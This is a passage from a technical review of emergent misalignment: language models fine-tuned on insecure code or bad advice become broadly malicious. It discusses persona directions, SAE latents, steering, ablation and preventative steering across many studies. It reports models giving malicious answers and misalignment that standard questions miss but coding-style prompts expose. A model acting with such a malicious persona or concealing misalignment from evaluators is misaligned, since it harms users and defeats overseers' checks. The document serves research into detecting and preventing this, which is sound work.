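|---|---|---|---|
| Use raw grades and more revealing questions at 5% bad data | No change in behaviour | No change in behaviour | Behaviour is already worse |
| Compare the latent's strength where malice appears in health and code | The same | May differ | Depends on the questions |
| At a high dose, subtract only as much of the latent as training added | Malice mostly disappears | Malice stays | Either result |

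The third reading concerns measurement, so it is compatible with either of the other two. It therefore doesn't imply any particular result from subtracting the latent.

The best evidence for this comes from changing how the questions are asked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. On standard questions, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent at every dose up to 90 per cent insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. Misaligned answers appeared at a dose of 5 per cent, and the average rate rose with every increase in dose, reaching 22.3 per cent at a dose of 20 per cent and 25.0 per cent at a dose of 90 per cent.

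So a standard evaluation can miss misalignment at low doses, but this does not prove that it did in the earlier experiment. In these mixtures all the code was bad and all the chat was good, so a model could learn to misbehave only in settings that look like coding. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure answers to coding tasks, which gives a model no such cue. This difference in the good data probably also explains why 75 per cent insecure code caused mild misalignment on ordinary questions in one experiment and almost none in the other.

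Wang and colleagues also have some evidence that behaviour changes at lower doses than the main score suggests. On a broader set of 179 prompts, the first measure to exceed its baseline as the share of insecure code increased was the tendency to write insecure code. This early rise isn't surprising, since the model was trained directly on that behaviour. But it means that whether the latent rises before the behaviour depends on which behaviour one measures.

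The same ambiguity arises when researchers try to reverse misalignment. After Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned coding model on a small amount of correct health advice, its misalignment score fell to 0.5 per cent, but the toxic persona latent stayed above its original level. The latent may have been below the threshold for causing misaligned answers, or it may have indicated a problem that the questions no longer revealed. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden problems of this kind in a similar experiment. After they trained insecure-code models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, the models gave no misaligned answers to standard questions but still gave them when the prompt resembled coding.

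Results for a single question can differ quite a lot from the average. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4o models what they would wish for if they had one wish. Under the coding instruction, the share of misaligned answers was lower at some high doses than at some lower ones. They trained six models at each of three key doses, and the 95 per cent intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. A persona latent that rose steadily across these mixtures could not by itself explain this fall unless its effect on the answer reversed at high strength.

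### Persona-model collapse

All three readings assume that bad data strengthens a particular character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that it also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. In their account, the model starts to lose the distinctions between "assistant", "helpful" and concepts related to misalignment. The toxic persona latent might then rise because the assistant character has taken on a villain's traits, even though the model hasn't adopted a villain as its character.

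In one test, GPT-4o answered a moral questionnaire in the roles of 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role, it answered 30 questions ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. The original model chose 0 or 5 in 19 per cent of its answers. This rose to 73 per cent after training on insecure code and 48 per cent after training on secure code. Answers also became less consistent. Of the 3,000 combinations of role and question, 109 produced answers at least four points apart after training on insecure code, compared with two after training on secure code and none in the original model.

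Across four model families, Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code and 60 per cent after training on secure code, so much of the damage was not specific to bad data. Only the difference between these figures is evidence about emergent misalignment. General incompetence doesn't explain that difference well, since training on insecure code caused no detectable loss of accuracy on a test of general knowledge.

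Costa and Vicente also measured activations in one model, Qwen3-235B, as it processed 1,000 role descriptions. They calculated the effective number of directions in which activations varied between roles. Shifting every role by the same amount towards a dark character would not change this number. In the last layer, it was 10.5 per cent lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a fall about seven percentage points larger than after training on secure code. But averaged over all layers, the difference was only half a percentage point, and there was only one training run for each kind of code.

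These results suggest something besides a uniform shift, but they do not show that the collapse causes malice, since the collapse could itself be a by-product. The steering experiments do not rule out the collapse as the cause either. Adding a villain's traits should make answers worse, and subtracting them should make answers better, whether those traits came from a chosen character or from blurred boundaries between characters.

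The mixtures could help separate the two accounts because they vary the share of bad data, which Costa and Vicente did not do when they compared harmful training sets with harmless ones. If the latent rises at 5 per cent bad data while the model still keeps its roles apart as well as a model trained only on good data does, collapse cannot explain the early rise. If both change at that dose, either could be responsible. Costa and Vicente propose testing this more directly by training a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers in each role. If the assistant still turned malicious, emergent misalignment would not require collapse.

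## Changing the feature in a finished model

Adding the toxic persona direction to GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from misaligned versions made their answers less malicious. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A direction can pass the first test and fail the second, because removing it won't stop a behaviour that something else caused.

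### Enough for the behaviour, or needed for it

Steering and transplanting test whether a feature is enough to produce a behavior, while ablation tests whether the behavior depends on it. In steering, researchers usually take the direction from the same model or a close relative. In a transplant, they take it from one model and add it to another that never had the training in question, so the recipient's own fine-tuning cannot explain the result. Adding or removing any large vector can disturb a model, so all these tests need random directions of the same size as a control.

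Barez and colleagues define "sufficient" more strictly than most steering studies do. They call a set of components sufficient for a behaviour if it still produces the behaviour when researchers replace all activations outside the set with values from a different input. Steering leaves the rest of the model running normally, so it shows only that the feature is sufficient in combination with the rest of that model.

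Adding a feature and removing it can give different estimates of how much it matters. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) distinguishes two forms of activation patching. "Denoising" puts a component's value from a run with the behaviour into a run without it, and "noising" does the reverse. If malice requires two things together, as in the earlier example of a persona direction and harmful know-how, removing either one stops the malice, but adding only one has no effect. If either feature can produce malice alone, adding one works, but removing one has no effect while the other remains.

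### Persona directions in Qwen2.5-32B

Drake and Eberstadt ran both kinds of test. They calculated persona directions from models trained with LoRA on insecure code, by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. They then transplanted these directions between models that shared only their pretraining. One transplant was from a fine-tuned instruct model to the raw base model, and another was from a fine-tuned base model to an instruct model trained on secure code.

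Directions from three separate training runs produced 2.83 per cent misaligned answers on average, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. A fourth run gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to calculate a direction from. The effect is small, but it appeared on all eight test questions. Because the direction came from answers to those same questions, Drake and Eberstadt also tried 20 new ones on the base model. The rate of misaligned answers was 6.3 per cent with the persona direction, 3.4 per cent with a random one and 3.8 per cent with neither.

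The ablation test used a model trained on bad medical advice with full fine-tuning, because it had more misalignment to remove. Removing the model's own persona direction at one group of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent, a 54 per cent reduction. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22 per cent, and removing the insecure-code direction did not reduce it either. Removing the model's own direction at every layer cut the rate to 3.1 per cent but also made the answers less coherent. These results all come from one training run. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), removing a medical model's own direction likewise lowered misalignment, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it.

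These results do not show that any single direction is both sufficient and necessary for misalignment. The insecure-code direction was sufficient in the base model but not necessary in the medical model. The medical direction was partly necessary in the medical model, but transplanting it into the base model had only a modest effect, which was clearly distinguishable from the controls only at the highest strength.

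Drake and Eberstadt also built a persona vector without using a misaligned model. They gave the original instruct model system prompts that asked for evil or ethical behaviour and took the difference between its average activations under the two kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on the eight standard questions when they added each direction. The first two rows come from a single, larger set of transplant runs.

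| Direction | Model it was added to | With the direction | With a random direction | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From insecure-code models | Base | 3.55% | 0.90% | 0.55% |
| From insecure-code models | Instruct, trained on secure code | 3.35% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| From insecure-code models | Original instruct | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| From evil and ethical prompts | Base | 3.88% | 0.88% | 0.25% |
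| From evil and ethical prompts | Instruct, trained on secure code | 1.12% | 0% | 0.12% |
| From evil and ethical prompts | Original instruct | 11.50% | 0% | 0% |

The third row is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the insecure-code direction mediates misalignment. Training the original instruct model on insecure code with LoRA moves its activations along that direction and makes it misaligned. But adding the direction to the same model, at twice the strength used in the transplant, produced no misaligned answers out of 800. Perhaps the direction causes misalignment only in combination with other changes from training. Drake and Eberstadt suggest, but haven't tested, that the direction contains components specific to the fine-tuned model that don't produce misalignment in the original.

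The vector from evil and ethical prompts was enough to cause misalignment in all three models, but it does not seem to be necessary. When Drake and Eberstadt removed it from the medical model, 27.3 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 21.0 per cent without any ablation. This was a weak test, because they removed the vector only at the last layer, where little computation remains. When they removed it at every layer, only 26 per cent of answers were coherent prose. They therefore don't claim that the vector is necessary.

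### Features that start misbehaviour and features that stop it

Vetter and colleagues steered four open-weight models with 25 to 39 SAE latents each. They chose latents that fine-tuning on bad advice had strengthened or weakened and whose labels suggested a link to misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one latent made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35 per cent misaligned. This latent normally activates on attempts to push a chatbot into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. In the other three models, the most effective latents reached 35, 25 and 16 per cent, while fine-tuning reached about 27 per cent in each.

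The latents that produced the most misalignment were not always good at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest latent failed to realign models across the three kinds of bad advice (medical, legal and security). Subtracting a different Gemma 2 latent, linked to megalomaniac declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1 per cent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the latent matches whatever drives that model's misalignment.

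The "helpful assistant" latents in GPT-4o show the opposite asymmetry. Restoring them suppresses misalignment, but subtracting them from the original model causes little misalignment. OpenAI used the same large steering strength for both tests. Most of the ten latents that best realigned models relate to answering questions or giving advice, though one responds to grief-filled notices. Vetter and colleagues found similar latents in open models, and strengthening one linked to safety warnings reduced misalignment in a Qwen model from 20.7 to 2.5 per cent.

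So losing the assistant features is not enough to make a model malicious. It is less certain whether the loss is necessary. Adding an assistant direction at a large fixed strength might restore what training removed, or it might overpower a malicious tendency that had another cause. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to measure how much of the feature was lost in training and add back only that amount.

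### Steering strength is a second kind of dose

Steering experiments also produce dose-response curves, with the steering strength α as the dose instead of the amount of training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, adding persona directions to the original Qwen2.5-14B produced more misalignment as α increased, up to 45.4 per cent. This was higher than the rate in the fine-tuned comparison model, and a random vector of the same size had no effect.

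Other curves turn downwards. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the most misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B at a moderate steering strength. At higher strengths the text broke down, so the fall in misalignment was not a return to safe behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three curve shapes among five traits in one model. The effect of steering for autonomy or deference grew with strength until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate steering made performance worse, while strong steering produced a new, stable pattern of behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour. Neither the length of a vector nor the accuracy of the probe it came from predicted the shape.

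A dose-response curve shows how the feature affects behaviour, but only part of it is relevant to what happened in training. In the hypothetical car-advice experiment, training on bad advice raised the average projection on the persona direction from 0.2 to 2.4, so a researcher has to look at the curve between those values to learn whether the feature mediates the effect of training. Suppose steering the projection up to 10 makes 60 per cent of answers malicious, but steering has no effect below 5. The feature then strongly affects behaviour under steering but contributes nothing to the effect of training.

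Researchers often steer far outside the natural range. They usually choose the strength by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers typically had to set a feature outside its observed range to get interesting results, often at up to ten times its maximum. They suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, while related features are normally active together. In a study described in the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), 44.7 to 100 per cent of activations, depending on the autoencoder, had sizes outside the normal range under moderate negative steering.

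The 62 per cent misalignment rate that Vetter and colleagues reached by steering this latent in Gemma 3 therefore doesn't show that the latent accounts for the 35 per cent rate produced by fine-tuning. Steering may have raised the latent further than fine-tuning did, or fine-tuning may also make changes that reduce misalignment. Comparing the two rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

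Training data can also strengthen such a feature without producing the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated each of 23 latents that could cause misalignment when steered. Fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 documents for a latent made that latent more active in 21 of the 23 cases, but the models often wrote web-like text instead of answering the question. When the researchers cleaned up the documents for three of the latents and paired them with suitable prompts, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time.

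GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, and training on them produced up to 10.4 per cent misaligned answers, with less than 10 per cent incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced 4.0 per cent in the same model, so both the content and the way it was written seem to matter. The human-written text may have strengthened the latents too little, or incoherence may have hidden its effect. Another possibility, suggested by Vetter and colleagues, is that fine-tuning on synthetic answers attaches a character learned in pretraining to the assistant's role, in which case strengthening the character's features is not enough by itself.

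### Setting the feature to its level at each data dose

A stricter test uses the data dose-response curve to choose the steering strengths. A researcher first measures the feature in models trained at each dose of bad data. She raises the feature to each of those levels in the model trained only on good data, and compares its behaviour with that of the model trained at that dose. She also does the reverse, lowering the feature in each model trained on bad data to its level in the good-data model. This extends the crossover design of Imai and colleagues to every dose.

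The first three columns below repeat the car-advice example, and the last two show invented results for the test.

| Share of bad advice | Average projection | Malicious answers after training | Good-data model raised to this projection | Trained model lowered to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.7 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| 75% | 1.8 | 16% | 6% | 9% |
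| 100% | 2.4 | 24% | 9% | 13% |

At the full dose, raising the feature alone produces 9 percentage points of malice, while lowering it in the trained model removes 11 (from 24 to 13 per cent). The feature therefore accounts for a little under half of the effect, and the gap between 9 and 11 suggests that it interacts slightly with something else that training changed. If the feature accounted for the whole effect, the fourth column would match the third and the last would be zero throughout. A by-product would show the opposite pattern, with zeros in the fourth column and the last column matching the third.

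Intermediate doses are valuable because a steered model might match a trained one at a single dose by chance, but an unrelated mechanism is unlikely to reproduce the whole curve if the researcher can't tune the steering strength to fit it. Hill similarly argued that a rival cause has to match the gradient at every step.

The researcher should match the measured projection rather than α, because the same α can move a feature by different amounts in different models. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that the strength needed to cause misalignment varied between models and subjects. Adding a constant to every token matches the feature's average but not its variation between tokens, which may matter if malice depends on a few tokens with high activation. She can compare the two models' activations on identical text to see how large this problem is. If raising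 one feature does nothing, she should also try raising several related features together, since they may normally act as a group.

Some published experiments include parts of this test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran base and fine-tuned models on the same fine-tuning data and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's along the direction of the average difference between the two. This worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions much more than the same replacement along random activation differences. The intervention sets the feature to its level before fine-tuning, as the stricter test requires, but the study used a single dose and measured prediction loss instead of misbehaviour. In one of the models, Gemma 3, replacement along any direction was disruptive because fine-tuning had shifted its activations so much.

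*BLOCK-EM* (2026) measured misbehaviour after making the earlier layers of a misaligned model more like those of the base model. The later layers became less able to produce misaligned answers, which the paper calls weak but consistent evidence that the earlier layers matter. This intervention locates part of the cause, but it changes far more than one feature. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) also looks for the activations responsible for the difference in performance between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but it doesn't examine how that difference grows with the amount of training data.

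### Backups and unnatural activations

An ablation can fail to change a behaviour because another pathway compensates. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found an example in how Llama 3.1 8B represents the relation between a word and a more general one, such as "dog" and "animal". Adding a few SAE latents easily strengthened the signal for this relation, but removing them did little to weaken it, because the model represents the relation redundantly. The opposite relation, from "dog" to "beagle", was easy both to strengthen and to remove. They measured these effects on a probe, so the effects on the model's answers might be different.

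A feature can return after researchers remove it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes three failed attempts to edit the tendency towards misalignment out of a model's weights. In one case, about 97 per cent of the signal re-formed inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that a feature plays no part. Removing several candidate features together, or the same feature at several layers, makes it harder for a backup to compensate. But larger interventions damage the model more, as the loss of coherence in Qwen2.5-32B shows, so they need to be compared with random interventions of the same size.

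Interventions can also create activations that the model would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even when every inserted value is natural. Suppose a model's activations for some concept fill a circle of radius r around (0, 0), so that (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural activations. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. They also found that three common intervention methods moved activations away from their natural distribution in real networks. Matching a feature to its natural level reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

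Some of these departures are harmless, such as those that have no effect on later layers. Others are dangerous because they activate a pathway that is inactive in normal use. The behaviour may then change as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works. An effect that appears at low strengths and within the natural range is less likely to arise this way. Grant and colleagues also reduced the problem in a model with 7 billion weights by adding a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. This did not reduce accuracy on the behaviour they were studying.

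### Illusory directions and rival explanations

In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described a subtler failure, in which changing a subspace alters behaviour even though the model doesn't use that subspace to represent the concept. Some algebra shows how this can happen. Let n and d be two directions of length one at right angles. The activations vary along n with the concept, but later layers ignore n. Later layers respond to d, but the activations never vary along it. Now combine them into a single direction:

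v = (n + d)/√2

Suppose two prompts differ only in the concept, so their activations differ by 2n. If a researcher patches the value along v from the second prompt into the first, the activations change by

(v · 2n)v = √2 v = n + d

The patch moves the activations one unit along d, which no ordinary prompt does, and this changes the output. The direction v passes two tests, but it tracks the concept entirely because of n, and patching it changes behaviour entirely because of d.

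A search for the direction that changes behaviour most can easily find such a combination. A direction calculated as a difference between average activations is less likely to be one, because it contains only components that differ between the two groups of answers. A researcher can also split a direction into parts and patch each one separately. In this example, patching n does nothing, and patching d also does nothing because the activations don't naturally differ along d.

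A real effect may still be compatible with several explanations. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, researchers can match any causal account of a computation to a neural network by using a powerful enough nonlinear map between the account and the activations. The map itself can then perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Persona directions allow much less freedom, because each is a single straight line that researchers can fix before testing its effect on new questions.

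Even with that restriction, more than one explanation is possible. Vetter and colleagues found nine latents in Gemma 3 that could each produce misalignment. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from insecure-code models and the one from evil and ethical prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.55, yet both produced misalignment in the base model. Showing that one direction can cause misalignment therefore does not establish whether the training data acted through that direction, another, or several at once.

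## Changing the feature or the data during training

Steering or ablating a finished model happens after the training data has had its effect, so it may not show how the data produced that effect. Even if the finished model's malice depends on a direction, training might have made the model malicious without it.

Ablating a direction in a finished model tests whether the model's behaviour now depends on that direction. It is like closing a bridge that carries most of a town's food. The shops would run short, but if the bridge had never been built, hauliers would probably have used a ferry. To find out whether training would have produced the same behaviour by another route, researchers have to intervene while the model is learning.

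### Adding the direction so that the weights need not learn it

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering, a method that keeps a model from turning evil by adding an "evil" direction to its activations during fine-tuning. The researcher gets the direction v from contrasting prompts, as Drake and Eberstadt did for one of their persona vectors. She adds αv to the activations at one layer while the model trains on the bad data, and stops adding it when training ends.

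Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o can learn to fit bad answers by strengthening a malicious character. If steering already supplies that character during training, strengthening it further reduces the loss by less, so the weights change less. The character should then disappear when the steering stops.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested the method independently in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, with and without steering at α = 5. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions and to new questions on the topic of the training data.

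| Training data | Unrelated questions, no steering | Unrelated questions, steered in training | Same topic, no steering | Same topic, steered in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Misalignment on unrelated questions fell by 97 per cent on average. But with three of the datasets, the models also gave bad advice much less often on the topic they were trained on, so they may have learned less from the data. The problem was worse in the version with 32 billion weights. When this version was trained on medical data, steering cut its misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 35.4 to 0.4 per cent, but also cut its bad medical answers from 64.3 to 3.2 per cent.

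Weaker steering gives better evidence. At α = 1, 2.5 per cent of the answers that the 7B model trained on medical data gave to unrelated questions were misaligned, while 52.6 per cent of its medical answers were bad. A general failure to learn does not easily explain this result, because the model had fully learned the narrow behaviour but hardly any of the broad one. Training on legal advice produced no such separation, and with insecure code, steering at the same strength left more than half of the answers to unrelated questions incoherent. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

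Adding an evil direction during training also affects learning that has nothing to do with evil. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model to answer questions in Faroese. Its score rose with every increase in steering strength, from 40.7 per cent without steering to 48.9 per cent at α = 5, averaged over five runs. They suggest that the vector may limit overfitting, but they don't know why it helps. Like the head lice result in the study of alcohol and tuberculosis, this result is a check on the causal explanation, and it shows that the intervention does something besides removing the pressure to become malicious.

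In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, the side effect was harmful. Ordinary training raised a 3B model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66 to 91 per cent. With the evil direction added at α = 1, accuracy stayed at 66 per cent, and at α = 5 it fell to 38 per cent. A likely reason is that the steered model wrote too few good answers to learn from.

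### Removing the direction throughout training

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed concept-ablation fine-tuning in 2025. The method removes chosen directions from the activations on every training pass, and the model is then tested without the ablation. The team chose the directions by interpreting SAE latents and the main directions along which activations vary. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

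Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version, which they call persona-orthogonal fine-tuning. They ablated a single direction, the one they had calculated from the answers of models already misaligned by insecure code, while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on that code with LoRA. Across three seeds, the share of misaligned answers was:

| Training on insecure code | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
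|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.75% | 5.12% | 5.50% |
| Persona direction ablated | 1.62% | 0.75% | 1.12% |
| Random direction ablated | 4.38% | 4.50% | 6.00% |

Ablating the persona direction prevented about three-quarters of the misalignment, while ablating a random direction made little difference. The models still learned to write insecure code. In the first seed, 8.0 per cent of their coherent code was insecure after persona ablation, compared with 10.4 per cent after random ablation.

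Ablation and preventative steering affect learning in different ways. When a researcher adds a fixed vector to h, any change that training makes to h still reaches the later layers. When she ablates v, she erases every change along v before it can affect the output. Strengthening the direction at that point no longer reduces the loss, so training has no reason to do it. (Layers after the ablated ones can still add the direction back.)

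To investigate why training on insecure code would strengthen a malicious persona, Drake and Eberstadt steered the original instruct model slightly towards the persona direction before fine-tuning and measured how the loss changed. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code, so steering towards the persona made the code easier to predict. A random direction had a slope of about zero. But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the effect applied to code in general, and only the difference of 0.15 was specific to insecure code.

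A fall in misalignment under this kind of ablation is stronger evidence for the direction's causal role than no change would be against it. If misalignment had stayed near 5 per cent, the direction might still have carried the whole effect in ordinary training, because blocking it could have led the model to develop a different malicious character, like the ferry in the earlier example. For the same reason, the fall of three-quarters shows only how much misalignment the training failed to produce by other means once the researchers had blocked the direction, not how much of the effect passes through the direction in ordinary training.

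### Steering away from the persona increased misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt also tried the opposite of preventative steering. They fully fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice and subtracted the medical persona direction from the activations at three layers throughout training. The finished models were more misaligned, although subtracting the direction might seem a good way to prevent the harm if the data caused misalignment by strengthening that direction. The table shows averages over three seeds, except for the random directions in the smaller model, where it shows the range.

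| Model size | No steering | Steered away from the persona | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| 32 billion weights | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Misalignment rose in all six pairs of runs. Random vectors of the same size left it at or below the level without steering, so a general disturbance does not explain the rise. Because random vectors sometimes lowered misalignment, part of the protection that Kaczér and colleagues found with preventative steering might come from adding any large vector. They compared the method with other defences but not with a random direction. Their 97 per cent fall is much larger than the falls seen here, though, so this effect is unlikely to be the main explanation.

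Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the steering. Suppose the persona direction helps the model fit the bad medical answers. Subtracting it during training makes those answers harder to predict, so the loss rises, and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss) strengthens the direction. When the subtraction stops at test time, the added strength remains.

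The same process could explain both this result and preventative steering. Let p be the projection on the persona direction that the weights produce, and let s be the amount that steering adds, so that later layers receive p + s. In the car-advice example, ordinary training on bad advice raises p from 0.2 to 2.4. Suppose that 2.4 fits the bad answers best, and that training adjusts the weights until p + s reaches it. Then p ends up at 2.4 − s.

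| During training | Projection that later layers receive | Projection in the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Add 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Subtract 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Ablate the direction | 0 | about 0.2 |

Adding 2.2 supplies everything the model would have learned in training, so the weights stay at their initial values. Subtracting 1 gives the finished model a stronger persona than ordinary training would. Ablation leaves the projection near its starting value, because changes in p cannot affect the loss.

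Real compensation is probably incomplete and may involve more than one direction. The calculation predicts that stronger steering away from the persona will cause more misalignment. In the first seed of the 7B model, the share of misaligned answers rose from 24.0 per cent without steering to 37.8 per cent at a strength of 2 and 51.2 per cent at a strength of 4. In the one seed of the 32B model that was steered at both strengths, the figures were 22.1, 33.5 and 31.3 per cent, so doubling the strength did not increase misalignment further.

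This kind of steering therefore doesn't set F to a chosen value. The weights adapt to the steering, which is absent when the researcher measures the behaviour. In the calculation, subtracting from the feature during training makes it stronger in the finished model. A researcher who assumed she had lowered F would conclude from the rise in misalignment that the persona direction suppresses malice, when it actually increases malice. She needs to measure the projection in the finished model before she can interpret the result.

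Drake and Eberstadt take the rise as a sign that the persona direction mediates the misalignment caused by bad medical advice. The rise suggests that the direction affects the loss, since training would have nothing to compensate for if later layers ignored it. But a model that has learned to add back the missing vector resembles an ordinary fine-tuned model with the persona direction turned up. Turning it up could increase malice even if the medical data alone produces malice by a different route. On this reading, the experiment adds evidence for the arrow from F to B but shows little about how the data acts without intervention.

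Transplanting the medical direction into the 32B base model had only a modest effect, which is one objection to this reading. For the reading to hold, the same amount of the direction would need to have a larger effect in a model that had been learning from bad advice. Subtracting only the surplus projection from the finished model would test this reading directly. If misalignment returned to the level of the model trained without steering, the surplus alone would account for the rise.

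### Steering towards the persona on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt next asked whether steering towards a persona during training could create misalignment. Full fine-tuning on insecure code hardly misaligns Qwen2.5-32B, so they trained it on that code while adding the medical persona direction. Over three seeds, 12 of 2,400 answers were misaligned with steering, and the same number without it. Adding a random direction instead gave 14. These figures are compatible with steering raising the misalignment rate by at most about 0.35 percentage points, whereas LoRA training on the same code gave 3.4 per cent misaligned answers.

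They conclude that a direction can be enough to cause misalignment in a finished model even when steering during training cannot install that direction. The compensation account predicts this result, because adding the direction during training is the same operation as preventative steering and makes the model less likely to learn the persona. The persona's absence from the finished model is therefore weak evidence about whether the persona matters. The experiment also did not test prevention, because there was almost no misalignment to prevent.

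The steering changed the models in other ways too. In the first seed, the share of answers in coherent prose rose from 11 to 57 per cent, and steering along a random direction raised it nearly as much. Across the three seeds, the share of coherent code that was insecure fell from 19.5 to 15.9 per cent, which was not clearly higher than the 13.7 per cent for models trained on secure code. The steered models may therefore also have failed to learn part of what models normally learn from the data.

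Ablating a persona direction reduced misalignment from insecure code, while subtracting one increased misalignment from medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to the data. Insecure code never states a harmful intention, so the persona is only a shortcut for that task, and a model that cannot use it learns the code directly. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, and the persona is part of a larger solution that training rebuilds when an intervention counteracts it.

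This may be right, but the two experiments differ in more than their data. One ablated the direction and the other subtracted a fixed amount, and these interventions have opposite effects in the calculation above. One used LoRA and the other full fine-tuning, and they intervened at different layers. The results of Kaczér and colleagues fit the simpler explanation, since adding an evil direction protected models against bad medical advice as well as insecure code. The most useful missing experiment would be to ablate the persona direction during training on bad medical advice. If misalignment fell, the difference between ablating and subtracting would explain more of the contrast than the difference in data.

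### Holding part of a circuit fixed

Researchers had intervened on learning in this way before they studied personas. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that make a model more likely to predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. These heads often appear suddenly during training. Singh and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and "clamped" parts of the circuit, imposing chosen activations on every pass throughout training. They took the idea from optogenetics, a method neuroscientists use to switch brain cells on and off with light. By clamping different parts and watching the rest develop, they identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change.

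Training cannot change clamped activations, so clamping prevents the compensation that complicates steering, at least in those activations. Other parts of the network can still adapt, and the researchers wanted to observe that adaptation in these experiments.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studied a model that learns to fill in missing words. During training, some of its attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers added a term to the loss that discouraged this pattern. Suppressing it throughout training damaged the model's grasp of grammar, but suppressing it briefly produced a better model than ordinary training did. Unlike the effect of steering, the effect of this penalty remains at test time because the penalty changes the weights. Whether a feature helps can therefore also depend on when in training it is removed.

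### Removing or repeating the data that builds a circuit

Researchers can also leave the network alone and change its data. They first have to decide which of perhaps a million passages to change. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, made this choice with influence functions, which estimate how a quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a passage z and a score f that measures how well a particular attention head does its job, the estimate is

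I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the passage, the direction in weight space that increases that loss fastest, and ∇f is the gradient of the head's score. Training on z moves the weights roughly along −∇L(z), so the formula estimates whether that movement would also raise the score. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse accounts for the rest of the data constraining the weights more in some directions than in others. To make the calculation practical, Chen and colleagues approximated H and considered only the head's own weights.

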